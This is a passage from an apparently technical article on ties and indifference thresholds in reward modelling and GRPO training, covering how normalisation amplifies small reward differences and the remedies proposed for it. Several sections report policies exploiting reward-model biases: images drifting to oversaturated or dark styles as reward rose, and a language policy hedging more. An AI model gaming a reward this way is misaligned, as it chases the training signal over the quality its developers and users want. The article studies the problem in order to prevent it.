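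Incomparable answers do more damage because nobody labels them as incomparable. Suppose judges tie 20% of ordinary pairs with equal rewards, but 60% of pairs that are hard to compare. If the data contain equal numbers of each, a single fitted threshold would be 0.85, more than twice the 0.41 that the ordinary pairs alone would give. With ε fixed at 0.85, the Rao–Kupper model would estimate a true reward difference of 1 between two ordinary answers as about 1.27, because it expects more ties than the judges give. For the incomparable pairs, the tie penalty pulls the two rewards together even though the judges never said the answers were close in quality.

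*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own preference strength θ and tie parameter τ, with win, tie and loss probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^τ and e^(−θ). This is Davidson's model with d = 2θ and a separate κ for every pair. Frequent ties on a pair can then raise τ without implying that the two answers have similar rewards.

One vote can't determine two numbers, so the method needs several judges for each pair or must rely on its prior assumptions. It also estimates how often each human judge confuses one verdict with another, and how strongly each AI judge favours a position. On a public collection of rated summaries, the method's uncertainty was higher where people disagreed more. But its tie label covers ties, ambiguity and practical equivalence, so we can't tell from a high τ which of these the judges meant.

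Asking the judges what they meant is simpler. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate keys for "tie" and "can't tell", and arenas already separate "tie" from "both bad". A short follow-up question on a sample of ties could ask whether the judge saw no difference, saw one that didn't matter, or couldn't weigh the answers against each other. With the potato chips, more people stated no preference when they were given more ways to do so. The question should therefore come after the vote, so that it doesn't change the number of ties.

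## Small reward differences when a policy is trained

Even if a reward model gives two equally good answers almost the same reward, training can magnify the small difference that remains. This happens in group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek published in 2024. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight. A reward model scores them, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

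advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change.

Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71. The mean is 0.705 and every reward is 0.005 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are the same. GRPO therefore treats the two groups identically, although under the Bradley–Terry formula a reward difference of 0.01 means that the higher-reward answer is preferred only slightly more than half the time.

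With an indifference threshold of ε = 0.05, the first four answers would tie. If they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no signal. The second group would keep its advantages of −1 and +1.

How much a small reward difference is amplified depends on the rewards of the whole group. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0.70 and 0.71, the advantages of the last two answers differ by only 0.03. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example in which the advantages of two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 differ by 2.0 in a group of two, but by about 0.9 when the group also includes two worse answers.

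Random errors in the rewards push the policy in different directions on different prompts, so they partly cancel out. They still make training less steady, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates especially noisy for prompts with little variation in reward. A consistent bias is worse because it doesn't cancel out. If a reward model gives slightly darker images an extra 0.01, every group of otherwise equal images pushes the policy towards darker images as strongly as a large reward difference would.

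### Win rates instead of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe this kind of failure in image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev with GRPO and two reward models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. Under HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. Under UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Wang and colleagues blame an "illusory advantage", which arises when GRPO divides tightly clustered scores by their small standard deviation. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, which fits this explanation, but two reward models are not much evidence.

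Their remedy is to replace scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the policy draws eight images, a second model picks the better image in each of the 28 pairs, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A control experiment kept the UnifiedReward scores but converted them into win rates. The table shows how well the images matched their prompts on UniGenBench, a test that the same researchers built:

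| Training | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 |

Direct comparisons beat UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points. Converting the scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 points of that gap, and the other 5.14 came with the change of judge.

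Converting scores to win rates adds no threshold and still amplifies small differences. In the example with four answers, 0.70 and 0.71 become win rates of 0 and two thirds, which GRPO turns into −1 and +1 as before. If eight images have eight different scores, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the best image gets an advantage of 1.53 whether it is slightly or far better than the rest. Wang and colleagues correctly point out that win rates vary more within a group than scores do, but the conversion has then already magnified the small differences before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

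The conversion reduced the drift towards dark images. This may be because it limits the influence of extreme scores. When one of eight images scores far above the rest, its advantage can be as high as 2.65, but with win rates it can't exceed 1.53 unless some images tie. Random mistakes also did limited harm. When the researchers flipped 10% of the comparisons, the score fell from 69.46 to 67.92.

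### Leaving out the division

A simpler remedy, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.70 and 0.71 then give advantages of −0.005 and +0.005, a hundredth of what rewards of 0 and 1 give. This removes the amplification without adding a threshold, so even the smallest difference still counts in proportion to its size.

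*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests this change on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The gains were 5.3 and 3.5 points with two versions of the reward that also encouraged varied answers. On maths problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, the division made little difference. The paper attributes this to right-or-wrong rewards having no noise to amplify.

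*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also finds little effect on school maths problems. Four variants of GRPO, one of them without the division, finished within four percentage points of each other. The runs ended after only 80 steps, while every variant was still improving.

Fractional rewards are riskier. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a language model recommends items, and its reward can be the share of 40 people who named the item. Suppose one recommendation in a group of eight matches an item that a single person named, and the other seven match nothing. Its reward is 1/40, but after scaling within the group its advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One run with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, although another, with a control on length, trained normally. The researchers instead gave a reward of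 1 to any item that at least one person had named. This keeps the scaling stable, but an item named by one person then earns the same reward as an item named by all 40.

The division can also distort probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a language model to forecast events, using rewards that are highest when the stated probabilities are honest. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

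Removing the division can worsen results when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Models trained with ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time. Those trained without the division did so 0% of the time, and their average accuracy was slightly lower.

### Making close rewards equal

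*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a true indifference threshold in GRPO training. In the paper, reward models scored answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament includes doubles. One model, Skywork V1, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8.

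Their method groups answers with similar rewards before passing them to GRPO. It runs the reward model four times on each answer, switching off a random 2% of the model's connections each time, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain the reward is. Answers can share a group only if, for every pair, the probability that their rewards differ by less than ε is high enough, usually above 80%. The method then gives the groups whole-number rewards in order, so all the answers in a group tie exactly.

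Grouping has to deal with the problem of Luce's coffee cups. Suppose three answers have precise rewards of 0, 6 and 12, and ε is 10. The method must group the middle answer with either the first or the last, so it treats one gap of 6 as a tie and the other as a full step.

Viswanathan and colleagues set ε by hand, using 13 prompts they wrote. They chose 10 for the two Skywork models, a reward difference that corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to one under the Bradley–Terry formula. No judge has a threshold that large. This ε compensates for the reward model's errors and does not measure human perception.

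Under this rule, uncertainty can separate answers that would otherwise share a group, even though it is normally a reason to trust a difference less. If each reward has a standard error above about 5.5, two answers with identical rewards fail the 80% test at ε = 10, so they don't tie. The uncertainty estimates may matter little in practice, since the number of runs per answer hardly affected the results.

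The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then tested the resulting policies on three benchmarks. Grouping improved 10 of the 24 results by more than one standard deviation, a lenient standard with only three runs per setting, and made no significant difference to the other 14. One of the 14 was a fall on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 51.6% to 33.4%, because one run had collapsed. The largest gains came with ArmoRM, a weak reward model on this task. Under the stronger penalty, grouping raised the MATH score of the policy trained with ArmoRM from 20.8% to 45.1%, still below the starting model's 47.2%.

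A controlled experiment gives clearer support. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs, 80% of which rewarded following instructions and 20% hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained with the raw rewards hedged more and more and got worse at following instructions. A policy trained with grouped rewards hedged much less and kept its performance on the main task.

A judge can also declare ties directly. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) train a model to answer questions about images. A judge model sorts the correct answers to each question into tiers and may put several in the same tier. Each answer gets one point for every answer below it and half a point for every tie. The program then subtracts the average score, so if all the correct answers tie, none gets a bonus or a penalty. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their own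 reasoning rose from 47.4% to 54.7%. Scoring each answer separately gave 52.3%, but the two methods differ in more than how they treat ties.

An indifference threshold applied after scores are standardised can still let small differences affect training. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train coding agents and let the policy rank its own failed attempts. They standardise the ranking scores and set any score within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero, so the zone treated as a tie shrinks with the group's spread. Unless all the scores are identical, at least one falls outside this zone, and the program then rescales the remaining scores to a fixed maximum. A group of almost equal attempts therefore still produces a full-sized bonus.

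The table shows the size of each advantage in the two groups of four under these treatments:

| Treatment | 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| Win rates, then GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| Zero zone after standardising, then GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| No division | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Ties below ε = 0.05, then GRPO | 0 | 1 |

Other methods reduce the influence of doubtful differences without a cut-off. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a reward interval and shrinks the difference between two answers' rewards when their intervals are wide. If both intervals extend 0.05 either side of the reward and the method's reference width is 0.1, a difference of 0.01 counts as 0.005. The same difference counts in full if both rewards are known exactly.

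*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) instead drops whole prompts. It measures how much the model's confidence varies between its answers to each prompt, then keeps roughly the tenth of prompts with the most variation, plus some hard cases. This removes many groups of near-equal answers but doesn't change how small differences are treated within the remaining groups.

### Good enough or not noticeably better

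A policy often has several objectives, and a threshold can determine when the next one counts. Gábor and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in 1998. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a later version, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. For each action, the algorithm estimates Q, the total future reward on each objective. It replaces Q with min(τ, Q), where τ is the lowest acceptable value, and keeps the actions that score highest on the first objective. Among those, it keeps the best on the second objective, and so on. An algorithm for ordered objectives also trained LORI's policies in the simulated cancer clinic.

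Like the cut-offs on harmlessness in language-model training, τ is a threshold on a level, and every action that reaches it is good enough. The indifference threshold ε applies to a difference instead, which can lead to different choices. Suppose a delivery robot has four possible policies, and safety, the share of trips without a near miss, comes before speed:

| Policy | Safety | Deliveries per hour |
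|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 10 |
| B | 0.95 | 12 |
| C | 0.91 | 14 |
| D | 0.89 | 20 |

With a level threshold of 0.90, A, B and C are all safe enough, so the robot uses C, the fastest of the three. It would choose C over A even though C has nine times as many near misses. It would also choose C over D, giving up six deliveries an hour for a safety gain of 0.02.

A difference threshold of 0.05 reverses both choices. A is safer than C by more than the threshold, so A wins. C and D count as tied on safety, so D wins on speed. But there isn't always a best policy under this rule, because B beats A on speed, C beats B on speed, and A beats C on safety, as in Tversky's cycles.

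Comparing every policy with the safest one avoids the cycle, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* takes roughly this approach. If a policy may fall at most 0.05 short of the safest, only A and B qualify, and the robot uses B. But the choice then depends on which other policies are available. If A is removed, B becomes the safest policy, C is within 0.05 of it, and the robot switches from B to C even though it wasn't using A.

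Level thresholds avoid these problems but are difficult to combine with standard reinforcement learning. Most algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from the best value that can be obtained afterwards. With a threshold on the total, the best next action also depends on what the policy has already collected. If the target is 10, a robot with 9 points can soon turn to its second objective, but one with 2 cannot. An algorithm that chooses actions using only the current situation gives both robots the same action. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, and that some failed even to reach the goal. They propose practical fixes and a different approach that optimises the policy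 directly.

### Small improvements can add up

Ignoring small differences also discards real improvements. Suppose the true quality of the eight answers in a group has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the rewards measure quality perfectly. With ε = 0.05, only about one group in a hundred has two answers that differ by enough to count. The policy would learn almost nothing, although twenty successive gains of 0.01 would have raised its reward from 0.70 to 0.90. GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation would keep these small differences at their true size.

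Random errors in the reward weaken this effect. If each reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer that is truly better by 0.01 leads by more than 0.05 in 39% of comparisons and trails by more than 0.05 in 34%. The better answer still wins more often, so training can pick up the improvement from many comparisons. The margin is similar without a threshold, when the better answer would lead in 53% of comparisons and trail in 47%. A threshold therefore does little harm when the errors are large and random. It also helps little, because those errors would mostly average out without it.

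The case for a threshold is strongest when small differences come from a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for hedging. But a consistent bias of 0.01 and a consistent improvement of 0.01 look the same in the rewards, so a threshold suppresses both. Viswanathan and colleagues tested grouping similar rewards on prompts with several correct answers. With grouping, a reward model called GRM treated 79% of equally good pairs as equal, up from 41%, but the share of unequal pairs it ranked correctly by a clear margin fell from 97% to 83%. They warn that grouping may slow learning and lower a model's peak ability.

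Other researchers treat ties as a defect. *IdeaReward* (2026) reports that judges limited to whole-number ratings often give equal scores to more than 40–60% of pairs of research ideas, while its own reward models tie on about 1% or fewer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a reward that reduces the share of tied pairs within groups by 2–58%. *Expand and Prune* (2025) keeps only the subset of images in each group whose rewards vary most.

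*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes furthest in this direction by enlarging the gaps between rewards. It argues that noise averages out while real differences remain. That holds for random errors, but enlarging the gaps would also strengthen a consistent bias.

Developers can check which kind of small difference they have before choosing ε. They could show judges pairs of answers whose rewards differ by less than the proposed threshold, while hiding the rewards. If judges prefer the higher-scoring answer 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons are usually enough to detect that preference, which would mean the threshold discards something people value. The judges would need to be careful, because hurried judges may share the reward model's bias.
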